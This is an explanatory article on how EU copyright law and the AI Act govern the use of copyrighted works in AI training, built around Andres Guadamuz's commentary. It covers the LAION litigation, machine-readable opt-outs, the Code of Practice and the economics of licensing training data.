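# Andres Guadamuz on the EU AI Act's Copyright Duties and Text and Data Mining Opt-Outs

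## 2019 to 2024: the mining exception and the AI Act's copyright duties

Two European Union laws govern the use of copyrighted works to train artificial intelligence (AI). The 2019 directive on copyright in the Digital Single Market (the DSM Directive) lets people copy works to analyse them by computer, within limits. The AI Act of 2024 is mostly about the safety of AI products, but it also requires companies that build large models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of what they trained on.

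Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar at the University of Sussex, follows both laws on his blog, TechnoLlama. He describes himself as a copyright minimalist. In March 2024, within days of the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act, he published *The EU AI Act and copyright* there, an early reading of the new provisions. Most of it has held up, though it misdescribes the position of open-source models.

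### Why training needs an exception

Copyright gives the owner of a work control over reproduction, and a copy counts even if nobody looks at it. To train a model, a developer crawls the web, downloads and stores what it finds, cleans the files and feeds them to the model. The Amsterdam copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais (2025), in *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, notes that these steps often involve reproductions in the legal sense. Some scholars had argued that copyright should not cover copies made only for a machine to analyse. Quintais thinks the AI Act has almost ended that argument in Europe, because its recital 105 treats the owner's permission as necessary unless an exception applies.

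The DSM Directive has two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM). Both depend on the definition in Article 2(2), which covers any "automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. The wording applies regardless of what the miner later does with the patterns. Quintais calls it mostly settled that the definition covers AI training, though some scholars disagree and the dispute has since reached the EU's Court of Justice.

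Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. They must store their copies securely and may keep them for research, including to check results later. Copyright owners cannot opt out of Article 3, and a contract cannot override it.

Article 4 allows anyone, including companies, to mine text and data for any purpose. Lawful access is again a condition, and the miner may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The main difference is that, under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner". For content publicly available online, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example. This reservation is commonly called the opt-out, and what makes one valid is disputed.

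Both articles must also satisfy the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions. An exception must cover special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder. Because the articles are part of a directive, each of the 27 member states wrote them into national law, with some variation.

Suppose a photographer puts a picture of a heron on her public website, and a university lab downloads it along with a few million others to study how well software can count birds. Article 3 applies because the lab is a research organisation, its purpose is scientific and it got the picture lawfully. The lab can therefore mine the picture even if the photographer has put a notice in her site's code refusing all mining.

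If a company that sells an image generator downloads the same heron picture, it can't rely on Article 3. Article 4 allows it to copy and mine the picture without paying or contacting the photographer, unless there is a valid opt-out notice. In that case, the company needs a licence, and copying the picture without one is infringement.

Both exceptions require lawful access, so neither would apply if the lab or the company bypassed a paywall to copy the heron picture. Neither the lab nor the company may post the picture in a public dataset, because the exceptions cover copying and extraction but not publication.

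This arrangement has a practical problem, because the photographer has no obvious way to find out that the company copied her picture. In May 2023 Quintais wrote in *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, on the publisher Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, that the opt-out relies heavily on people being able to see what is in the training datasets. By then the European Parliament was trying to address the problem.

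### How copyright got into the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate AI systems based on their risk. The original plan did not include copyright, but according to Guadamuz's TechnoLlama post, the rise of generative AI during 2022, especially ChatGPT, pushed the drafters to address it. A leaked Parliament text contained copyright duties in spring 2023. Parliament endorsed the final Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, followed on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July.

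Guadamuz says the AI Act's copyright provisions are "relatively weak" because they entered the negotiations late. They do not meet the calls for stricter changes to copyright law.

That is probably right, but some of what looks like weakness comes from removing a duty that no developer could have met. The 2023 draft would have made developers publish a summary of their use of training data "protected under copyright law". Quintais pointed out at the time that nobody could comply if this meant an itemised list of works and owners. Almost anything with a little originality attracts copyright, owners do not have to register their works, ownership differs from country to country, and records of who owns what are poor. He also complained that the duty had been added at the last minute without any assessment of its impact. The final Act requires a summary of the training content as a whole, whether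 or not it is protected.

### Guadamuz on the policy and the summary

Article 53 imposes the duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Points (a) and (b) of Article 53(1) concern technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Points (c) and (d) deal with copyright.

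Point (c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and honouring opt-outs under Article 4(3), including through "state-of-the-art technologies". Guadamuz read the general part as little more than a reminder to obey existing law. He gave more weight to the technology requirement, since providers would now have to adopt tools that detect opt-outs, which he called good news for the firms selling them. He also thought it "unequivocally clear" that the mining exception covers AI training, because a law about AI training requires developers to respect opt-outs from that exception.

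Quintais is unsure how much point (c) demands in practice. It could require providers to achieve compliance, to make an effort to comply, or only to have a document called a copyright policy. He thinks the last reading would be unsatisfactory and partly at odds with the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. On any of these readings, the duty binds only those who provide models. Common Crawl, which scrapes the web, and LAION, a German non-profit that assembles image datasets, do much of the mining on which commercial models depend, but Article 53 does not apply to them unless they also provide a model.

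Violating point (c) is also different from infringing copyright. The AI Act leads to administrative fines, and rightsholders cannot sue under it. They can complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, describes a possible indirect route to a lawsuit. If a provider's crawlers ignore a standard opt-out signal that the AI Office has approved, a national court might conclude that the provider also failed to respect the opt-out under the directive. The exception would then no longer apply, and rightsholders could bring an ordinary infringement claim.

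Point (d) requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office. Guadamuz called this the most potent copyright clause in the Act and expected it to be controversial. He reasoned from the lawsuits already under way, in which plaintiffs built their cases on what developers had disclosed about their training data. The developers who had disclosed it tended to be the ones sued, so requiring all developers to disclose would, on that logic, expose more of them to lawsuits.

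He nevertheless thought that transparency could help providers, "particularly in light of the stipulations in paragraph (c)". He does not explain why, but presumably a developer who has honoured every opt-out gains from being able to show it. Quintais's list of what a summary might reveal fits this reading, because each item could count for a developer as well as against it: whether the mining had a connection to the EU, whether the developer had lawful access, and whether it respected the opt-outs in place on a given site at a given time.

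Guadamuz wrote that the Act gives providers a bit more certainty that they won't be "sued out of existence" if they follow the rules. But recital 108 leaves the enforcement of copyright untouched, and recital 109 makes compliance with the Act "without prejudice" to copyright law. Even a perfect summary and policy are therefore only useful evidence, not a defence, if the copying itself was unlawful.

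### The open-source exemption

Guadamuz's post wrongly suggests that open-source developers can skip the copyright policy and the training-data summary. He introduced all four duties in Article 53(1) as a single transparency obligation, then described an exception to "the GPAI [general-purpose AI] transparency requirement" for open-source models. He concluded that developers have an incentive to release their models that way. The only limits he mentioned were that models posing systemic risk are not exempt and that the licence has to be a genuine free-software one.

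Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models only from points (a) and (b), which cover technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* text as consolidated in July 2026. Points (c) and (d) apply to every provider, open or closed. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page confirms this, on the grounds that publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, does not necessarily reveal much about what went into training it or how the developer complied with copyright law.

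Any incentive to go open-source therefore comes from lighter paperwork and has nothing to do with copyright. Open developers have to fill in the same form as everyone else, as the Swiss National AI Institute did for its open model Apertus 1.5 in *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

Guadamuz's reading of a separate exclusion, in Article 2(6), for models that exist solely for scientific research is better supported. He worried that companies might rely on models that research institutions had trained, but thought the wording vaguely suggested that a change of purpose would end the exclusion. Quintais reads the recitals the same way, with less hesitation, and concludes that the duties apply once someone puts a research model on the market.

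### What the summary contains

Guadamuz called the summary potent before its template existed, and he noted that the summary's reach would depend on the template. The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the summary into three parts. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model, and gives the amount of each type of data within very broad ranges. In the second, it lists its data sources. In the third, it describes how it processed the data, including steps relevant to copyright compliance and the removal of illegal content.

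How much developers must disclose depends on the source of the data. They must name large public datasets. They disclose little about data they have licensed, on the theory that the rightsholders were party to the deal and already know. They need to name other private datasets only if these are publicly known. For scraped material, they must describe their crawlers, the collection period and the kinds of site involved, and list domain names.

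That list covers the top 10% of all domains scraped, ranked by how much content the developer took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5%, or the top 1,000 domains. Developers don't have to list individual works, which in the Commission's view would go beyond a "summary". If a rightsholder asks whether a developer scraped a particular site that falls below the threshold, the Commission recommends that the developer answer but doesn't require it.

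This does little for the photographer with the heron. Her small website almost certainly falls outside the top 10%, so the list will not include it. If she had put the picture on a big photo-hosting service, the list might well include that service, but she still would not know whether the developer took her picture. She can write to the developer to ask, but it can ignore her.

A newspaper or a stock-photo agency is much better placed. It can look for its own domain, compare the collection period with the date it opted out, and take the result to a lawyer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya predicts in *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025) that rightsholders will go through the summaries with infringement claims in mind. Guadamuz had expected the transparency duties to give copyright holders "further tools to uncover potential infringement", and the template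 does that for large publishers, at least in principle.

The Brussels think tank Bruegel, which does not favour strong copyright in this area, thinks regulators left out small sites deliberately. *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) argues that negotiating with a small publisher can cost more than any fee the publisher would earn, so regulators spared developers from having to do it. Bruegel also warns that, as a side effect, training data may tilt further away from smaller languages and cultures.

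### When the duties bite

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act's timetable through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The dates for general-purpose models did not change, as the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows. The 2027 deadline for older models also remains in the consolidated Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

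During the year without fines, compliance with the summary duty, the most potent copyright clause in the Act, was very poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five summaries as of 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared.

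A provider that fails to comply now risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether the AI Office will use this power to enforce the copyright duties. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says it will hold more of the "technical compliance dialogues" it already has with developers of the most advanced models, and keep its formal powers in reserve. The document focuses on systemic risk. The AI Office will also not check whether a developer used a particular work, so rightsholders must still find that out themselves.

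### Models trained outside the EU

The drafters anticipated that developers might try to avoid these duties by training outside the EU. Under recital 106 (European Commission, *Recital 106*), anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market should have the copyright policy "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. The aim is to prevent anyone from gaining an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. Guadamuz's March 2024 post does not discuss this recital, which leaves a gap in his account of point (c).

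Quintais thinks the recital cannot do what it sets out to do. He argued this on the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2024) page and again in his two 2025 publications. (Meta and Google funded the think tank that published the June 2025 brief, though the argument predates it and the brief asserts his academic independence.)

Quintais's argument starts from the rule that copyright is territorial. Under EU conflict-of-laws rules, the law of the country for which someone claims protection governs infringement, so the applicable law depends on where the copying happened. Quintais borrows an example from the German scholar Alexander Peukert, in which a company does all its mining and training in Japan and then offers the finished model in Europe. Japanese law governs the copying, and it has a broad exception for uses that do not involve enjoying the work.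 Offering the model in Europe involves no further mining, so Article 4 and its opt-out do not apply, and the company has broken no EU copyright rule.

Recital 106 probably cannot change that result. Recitals explain the articles of a law and help courts interpret them, but they are not binding, and the Court of Justice has repeatedly held that they cannot create duties by themselves. Article 53 has no provision on training abroad. Barry Scannell's *All AIs on the EU* (2025) remarks on the same mismatch. In Quintais's view, a non-binding paragraph in a law only loosely about copyright should not override a basic principle of copyright law.

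Others disagree. Giuseppe Abbamonte makes the best of their arguments, which treats the copyright policy as a condition of market entry and so does not require copyright law to apply abroad. Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers who place models on the EU market from anywhere in the world, and product law routinely sets conditions for imported goods. Eleonora Rosati argues more boldly that mining abroad is functionally part of a process that ends in Europe, so EU law may govern all of it. Quintais replies that both EU copyright law and the AI Act treat training a model and marketing it as separate acts. That reply seems strong against Rosati but is weaker against Abbamonte, because Quintais himself accepts that a breach of the recital would be a breach of the AI Act, punishable by a fine, and not an infringement of copyright.

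The remaining dispute is over a few words in Article 53(1)(c), which requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright". If this means EU law only where EU law applies, the company in Japan has nothing to comply with, and Quintais finds it odd to fine a company that obeyed every copyright rule binding on it. If it means EU standards as a benchmark for any model sold in Europe, recital 106 merely explains the article and the objection is much weaker. Quintais's reading fits the article's wording better, although the stated purpose supports his opponents.

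The answer matters a great deal because, as Bruegel observes, hardly any leading models have been trained in the EU. Even Quintais accepts that the opt-out applies to their developers if the scraping has a clear connection to EU territory. But that connection is hard to prove when websites keep copies of their pages on servers around the world, since a photographer would have to work out which server the crawler copied her heron photo from.

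## September 2024 to 2026: valid opt-outs and the Code of Practice

Rightsholders who want to keep a work out of commercial AI training have to opt out validly, and the DSM Directive barely explains how. A court in Hamburg was the first to face the question, in a dispute over a stock photo.

### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, found some of his pictures in a LAION dataset and asked LAION to remove them. LAION replied that it had no pictures to remove, because the dataset contains only links to images and descriptions of them.

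That was true of the finished dataset, but LAION had copied pictures to make it. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reproduces a press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, describes the process. In the second half of 2021, LAION took a list of image addresses and descriptions from an existing American dataset and downloaded the images. It used software to compare each image with its description and discarded the pairs that did not match well enough. For the rest, it kept the address and description but not the image. The resulting dataset contains 5.85 billion pairs, which anyone can download for free and use to train an image generator.

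Kneschke sued over one of those downloads, a preview of his photo on a stock-photo site. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) names the site as Bigstock. The site's terms of use prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Rendle, Archer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Thousand Times No* that the ban applied to any purpose, including indexing and scraping, but did not mention text and data mining.

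The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim against LAION on 27 September 2024. LAION did not deny making a copy, but the court considered it a research organisation whose copying fell under the German version of Article 3. Although a dataset is not itself a discovery, the court thought it enough that LAION had made it so that people could later learn something from it, and had given it to researchers for free. Companies could use it too, but nobody had shown that a company controlled LAION.

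Rightsholders cannot opt out of Article 3, so Bigstock's terms did not affect the result. The judges still discussed the terms in a non-binding remark, and thought LAION would probably have lost under Article 4.

The judges pointed to the AI Act, which requires developers to find opt-outs with "state-of-the-art technologies". They thought these plainly include AI that can understand ordinary written language. A sentence in the terms of use may therefore count as machine-readable if AI can understand it, though the judges added that this depends on the technology available when someone uses the work. They also thought that Bigstock could opt out for Kneschke's picture even though it had only a non-exclusive licence, which would help photographers who leave opt-outs to an agency.

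### Whether plain language is enough

Guadamuz discussed the ruling the next day on TechnoLlama. He agreed with much of it, but called the remark on plain language "rather controversial" and said he did not find it particularly compelling. He explained that the prevailing opinion until then was that some automated process had to be able to read the reservation. But he accepted that recital 18 of the directive could allow reservations in text. This is a bigger concession than he made it sound, because the recital lists metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples of machine-readable means.

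By December 2025 he was more divided. On TechnoLlama, he called the idea that terms of service might suffice as an opt-out if AI can understand them "both pragmatically sensible and doctrinally questionable". He did not explain either judgment, but there is a good case for both.

The practical argument is that many creators cannot use the technical tools. The most common is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Only someone who controls the site can edit it. Thomas Sullivan, a lawyer for rightsholders who spoke on the panel with Rendle and colleagues, said copyright owners had told the US Copyright Office that they depend on the sites they license works to to opt out properly, and that they have no control over pirate sites. They also said that metadata attached to a work's file can disappear as the work moves around.

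Keller (2024) explains in *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers* that a robots.txt file gives instructions to named crawlers, so even an owner who controls the site has to keep watching for new ones and add each to the file. By contrast, anyone can write "no AI training" in the terms of use.

"Machine-readable" is difficult to interpret because the term must have some effect in the directive. Current language models can read almost any text, so if text qualifies whenever a capable AI can understand it, the condition excludes almost nothing. The legal effect of the same sentence would also change over the years as AI models improve.

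LAION told the appeal court that software must be able to find a restriction, interpret it and classify it correctly, with no risk of misreading. Otherwise, it argued, nobody could mine billions of items automatically, which is what the exception is for. Bigstock's terms illustrate the problem. Taken literally, they banned search engines as well as dataset makers, but a stock-photo site presumably wants people to find its pictures, so a crawler could not have reliably determined from the wording what Bigstock meant.

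The cost part of this argument has become weaker. A site usually has one set of terms however many pictures it hosts, and a cheap language model can read it. Ambiguity is harder to remove, but a developer can leave out any site whose terms its software cannot interpret. The developer loses some data by doing so, and the underlying disagreement between the two sides is whether the law should make it bear that loss.

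### What the Code of Practice requires

The AI Act left the details of the copyright policy to a Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and it came out on 10 July 2025, over two months late. Signing is voluntary. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, but those that do not sign have to show this in some other way.

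Signatories to the copyright chapter agree to write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and make someone responsible for it. The Code encourages them to publish a summary but does not require it. An earlier draft would have made them tell the public how they handle opt-outs.

Signatories may copy only lawfully accessible content when they crawl the web. They must not get around paywalls or similar barriers, and must skip sites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale.

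Signatories to the Code commit to obeying robots.txt. They promise to obey other machine-readable opt-out protocols, including metadata attached to a file, only if an international or European standards organisation has adopted the protocol, or if it is state of the art, widely used by rightsholders, and generally agreed on by rightsholders and developers in discussions run by the EU. The Code does not stop rightsholders from reserving their rights in other ways, but signatories make no specific promise to look for opt-outs written in terms of use.

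Signatories must build in proportionate safeguards against their models unlawfully reproducing training content. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, if the model is open source, warn against them in the documentation. The third draft had instead targeted memorisation, a model's retention of works in reproducible form. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the chair of the drafting group had doubts about that measure because memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition.

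Finally, signatories must name a contact person and let rightsholders, or the collecting societies that represent them, submit complaints electronically. Signatories must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. The Code gives complainants no right to compensation.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the Code of Practice by August 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions overreach. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with Article 53, since the AI Office supervises all providers.

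### Objections to the Code

In a joint statement at the end of July 2025, a broad coalition of European rightsholders' organisations also criticised the Code and the accompanying measures, calling them a missed opportunity to protect rightsholders' rights.

Rightsholders had won a concession during the drafting, though. The chair had argued that the Code could require full compliance only with robots.txt, because no other international standard existed, and only best efforts on other protocols. Rightsholders objected, as did COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights and the public domain and is not usually on their side in copyright disputes. Both thought robots.txt was a poor fit for music and film, which mostly reach people through other companies' platforms. Their objections led to the Code's wording on other protocols.

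COMMUNIA's main complaint is that the final text does not require developers to tell the public how they find and obey opt-outs. It argues that this disclosure would have helped the opt-out system more than the training-data summary does.

The drafters also deleted a duty to check datasets obtained from others, after every category of stakeholder had criticised it. This leaves a large gap, because the LAION case concerned such a dataset. A signatory's promises about crawling do not cover what LAION did in 2021, and Article 53 does not bind those who only make datasets. A developer that uses such a dataset can still be liable for its own copies under ordinary copyright law, but the Code does not require it to check how the dataset was compiled.

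Lawyers who advise developers found the chapter thin. In Pinsent Masons' *GPAI models code provides guidance but also leaves questions unanswered* (2025), Nils Rauer calls it "only food for thought and consideration". He cites the LAION case to show how hard it can be to tell whether someone may use material from a website, and regrets that the Code does not address models trained outside the EU.

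In his December 2025 post, Guadamuz wrote that clarity on opt-outs might come from the Code or from the EU's Court of Justice. The Code, by then five months old, leaves open whether an opt-out in plain language is enough. It could still bring some clarity through the list of agreed protocols, which the Commission had just begun to work on.

### The appeal court's test

Kneschke appealed, and on 10 December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled for LAION again. It agreed that the research exception applied. It then held that Article 4 also covered the copying, because Bigstock's terms were not a valid opt-out. The court did not need this second ground to decide the case, and Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny* suggests that it wanted to make the judgment harder to overturn.

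In *LAION Round 2*, published by Wolters Kluwer, Paul Keller, who works on copyright policy at the think tank Open Future, analyses the ruling. As he reads it, software must be able to read an opt-out and interpret it well enough that an automated process then leaves the work alone. The court took this largely from the official explanation of the German law, which says that mining must be able to run automatically in practice. Bigstock's terms failed partly because they did not mention mining, so a machine would have had to work out whether they covered it.

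Kneschke lost because he had not shown that software available in late 2021, when LAION made its copies, could have interpreted the terms and acted on them. Keller doubts that a court would decide the same way about copies made in 2025, now that language models are widely available.

Although the two Hamburg courts reached different results under Article 4, both judged the opt-out by the technology of the time. Guadamuz's doubts about the 2024 remark proved justified for the photo in the case, but they may well not be for a photo copied today. His December 2025 post does not discuss the appeal.

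Courts elsewhere have reached different conclusions, in cases that did not concern AI training. In *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, late in 2024, the Amsterdam District Court required that automated systems be able to detect and process a reservation in practice, but it did not require a particular technical standard. In October 2025, the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court held that a ban on scraping or data mining in a website's public policy page could be enough, which came close to treating any reservation published online as machine-readable.

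The Hamburg court allowed a further appeal because the legal questions were important, heise online's *AI Training* reports. The Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026. Less than a week after that date, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported that the judges were poised to refer the case, including the question of machine-readable opt-outs, to the EU's Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the judges' decision. A referral would probably delay a final answer by another year or more.

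### A photographer without robots.txt

Suppose the photographer who took the heron picture closes her website and moves her pictures to a portfolio service. She can write the terms of use for her pages, and she writes that nobody may mine her pictures or use them to train AI. But the service controls robots.txt and lets every crawler in. In 2026 a company that has signed the Code crawls the service, finds nothing in robots.txt to stop it and downloads the heron picture.

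The company has kept its specific promise on robots.txt, but it may still have infringed her copyright. Under the Regional Court's 2024 view, she has probably opted out. Under the appeal court's test, she would have to show that software available in 2026 could find her sentence, interpret it and skip her pictures. She has a much better chance than Kneschke because her terms mention mining and the software has improved greatly, but she would have to go to court to find out whether her opt-out is valid.

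Her difficulty is that robots.txt applies only to the site it is on. Keller calls such opt-outs location-based and contrasts them with unit-based ones, which attach to the individual work. Location-based opt-outs are easy for people who run their own sites and suit text on web pages, such as news, which changes too often to label piece by piece. But they do not follow a work to another site, so if a birdwatching magazine licenses the heron and puts it on its own site, the portfolio service's robots.txt has no effect there.

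An opt-out attached to the work suits pictures, music, films and e-books better, because these circulate as separate files. The photographer can put one into the heron file before she uploads it anywhere. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, has a data-mining field for this purpose in its photo metadata standard. Unfortunately many platforms strip metadata when someone uploads a picture. A registry avoids that by storing a digital fingerprint computed from the picture itself, which a developer can look up before training. This is what her options look like:

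| Opt-out | Can she set it? | Does it follow the picture? | Does the Code specifically require signatories to obey it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | No, the service controls it | No | Yes |
| Terms of use | Yes | No | No |
| Metadata in the file | Yes | Yes, unless a site strips it | Only if a standards organisation adopts it or the EU process agrees on it |
| EU fingerprint registry | Not until one exists | Yes | No |

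For now, the company has firmly promised to obey only one opt-out, and she cannot use it. She can ask the portfolio service to block crawlers from her pages, but it may well refuse.

### The Commission's list of protocols

According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, the Commission began a consultation in late 2025 on which opt-out protocols were workable and widely used. It then planned to seek general agreement through workshops, publish a list of the agreed protocols, and review the list at least every two years.

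Keller did not expect this to be easy, though in 2024 he thought that defining a shared vocabulary "should be a relatively straightforward step". Protocols can work together only if they share one, so that a crawler knows whether a signal refuses all mining, only AI training, or search as well. He then became an editor of a draft vocabulary at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the robots.txt standard. In the second part of *LAION Round 2*, he reports that this work had largely stalled by December 2025. The draft defined only two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and the group was not close to agreeing on either.

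Others had meanwhile made their own opt-out schemes. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, launched signals that distinguish training from search and from feeding content into a model. A group of mainly American publishers and content delivery networks released Really Simple Licensing, which can also include a price. TDMRep, a protocol from French publishers that covers all text and data mining, already existed, as did several schemes for labelling files. Keller concludes that opt-outs are still not workable at scale and that courts cannot fix this, because they can only rule on past events and the technology of that time. He fears that intermediaries will end up charging for access to the open web.

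The Commission held its first workshop on 2 June 2026 and published a summary report soon afterwards (CEPIC, *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop*, 2026). CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, asked the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata. The workshop produced no agreement. In *Copyright & AI*, Boniface de Champris (2026) writes that participants of all kinds objected and that the Commission postponed the second workshop.

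De Champris, writing for a technology industry blog, complains that the Commission kept the industry's trade associations out of the workshops. He considers none of the seven candidate protocols fit for purpose. He objects to file metadata because anyone can alter it, sites routinely strip it, and it does not reliably show who owns a work. He would rather leave the matter to bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. Rightsholders have reason to dislike that idea, because Keller reported little progress there and signatories are firmly bound only to robots.txt while there is no list.

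In October 2026 Creative Commons told the Commission in *Key Issues* (2026) that there was still no agreed standard and that crawlers do not respect even existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposed that the EU develop a standard and a registry of opt-outs. The Commission was already finalising a study of a registry based on digital fingerprints, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). With such a registry, the photographer could register the heron picture once, without asking the portfolio service or the magazine for anything. Somebody would have to pay for the registry, check that the people registering pictures own them, and settle disputes when two people claim the same one.

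## July 2025 to 2026: whether a licensing market for training data can work

A registry might let the photographer keep the heron picture out of AI training, but it would not pay her. EU law leaves payment to the market. Article 4 lets a company mine her picture for free until she opts out. After that, the company needs her authorisation, as the European Commission told Parliament in July 2026, and she can charge for it.

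The company must want the picture enough to pay, though, and it can choose from billions of others that nobody has opted out. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Reema Selhi of DACS, a British collecting society for visual artists, said it had tried to sell AI companies a bank of about 200,000 high-quality images, some of which existed nowhere else, but no company would pay. She thought the companies expected to get such material elsewhere for free. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the campaign group Fairly Trained, told the same hearing that he had managed an opt-out scheme at an AI company, and that fewer than 10% of those who could opt out did. If that rate is typical, AI companies will still have an enormous supply of free material.

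Britain has no exception for commercial mining, so companies declined to buy even where the law on paper favoured the artists.

### Guadamuz's four problems

In July 2025 Guadamuz gave four reasons on TechnoLlama for his view that licensing cannot work for AI training as it does for books and music.

One argument is that developers have already trained their models, mostly on the open web and without asking. A couple of years earlier, Guadamuz had told people at the London Book Fair that the models would still exist even if every AI company disappeared, and he advised the audience to start negotiating immediately. The argument is good for past training but weaker for future training, because developers keep training new models and need copies of the data each time. Newton-Rex says developers keep records of their data because they expect to train another model a year later.

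Guadamuz also pointed out that copyright usually pays authors when their work reaches an audience, and a model doesn't publish the works it was trained on. People might ask ChatGPT for the plot of *The Hobbit*, but they don't use it to read the book. The copying may still infringe, but he expects damages to be negligible in most countries without statutory damages. This argument is fair for training, but it fits less well when a chatbot looks up a news article and summarises it for the user, which is what several of the deals with publishers are about.

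His other two reasons concern price. A developer can buy one copy of a book and train on it. Each work is also such a small part of the training data that its share of any payment would not cover the cost of arranging that payment.

### What a novel would earn

Guadamuz did not work out an example, but it is easy to do. According to Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A novel of around 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens. If a developer set aside $1 billion for everything in the corpus and divided it equally by token, the novel would earn:

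$1 billion × 130,000 ÷ 15 trillion ≈ $8.67

That is less than the price of most new hardbacks, and the author may have to share it with a publisher.

The sum holds only if the novel appears in the corpus once, the payment covers one round of training, distributing the money costs nothing, and somebody claims a share for every token. If half the text were out of copyright or had no traceable owner, the novel's share would rise to about $17, though administrative costs would reduce it.

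The least realistic assumption is that every token is worth the same. Developers will pay more for text that is scarce or well edited. If books make up 1% of the corpus but receive half the money, the novel earns about $433. Actual prices can be much higher. According to Newton-Rex, HarperCollins has licensed books to AI companies for $5,000 each.

| How the developer pays | What the novel earns |
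|---|---|
| $1 billion, shared equally by token | $8.67 |
| $10 billion, shared equally by token | $87 |
| $1 billion, half of it for books that make up 1% of tokens | $433 |
| HarperCollins's price per book | $5,000 |

No developer could pay HarperCollins's rate for all its training data, because 15 trillion tokens would cost about $577 billion. But a developer could license some books at that rate. A billion dollars would cover 200,000, about as many as in Books3, a collection of pirated books that Newton-Rex says Meta, Apple and Nvidia used.

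Photographers do worse. If a developer divided $1 billion equally among the 5.85 billion pictures in LAION's dataset, the heron's photographer would earn 17 cents. Guadamuz called the value of a licensing market "negligible". That seems right for the heron photo and most web pages, but wrong for books that a developer particularly wants.

Matthew Sag, an American copyright scholar, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argues that one more work adds almost nothing to a corpus of trillions of tokens, so developers only have reason to negotiate with owners of large collections. There are few such owners, and they don't have enough text. Sag notes that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce 15 trillion tokens. He concludes that developers could not train the most advanced language models on licensed and public-domain material alone, though he accepts that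 this does not settle whether training on the rest is lawful.

Newton-Rex thinks this excuses developers too easily. He calls licensing "a solved problem" and says developers lack the will to pay. When he worked at Stability AI, it licensed 800,000 songs from an audio company in return for a share of revenue. He also knows of investors who turned down AI companies because those companies paid for data and their competitors did not.

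He has a point. A law that made every developer pay would remove that disadvantage and probably put more money into the pool, but it would not reduce the number of people sharing the money. Even if the pool were $10 billion, the novelist would get $87 and the photographer $1.71.

### Buying one copy and scanning it

Guadamuz took his argument about bought copies from an American case. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, a flexible defence in US copyright law. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought. Guadamuz agreed with the result, reasoning that authors have no exclusive right over training as such, and that if extracting information from a purchased book were infringement, reading it would be too.

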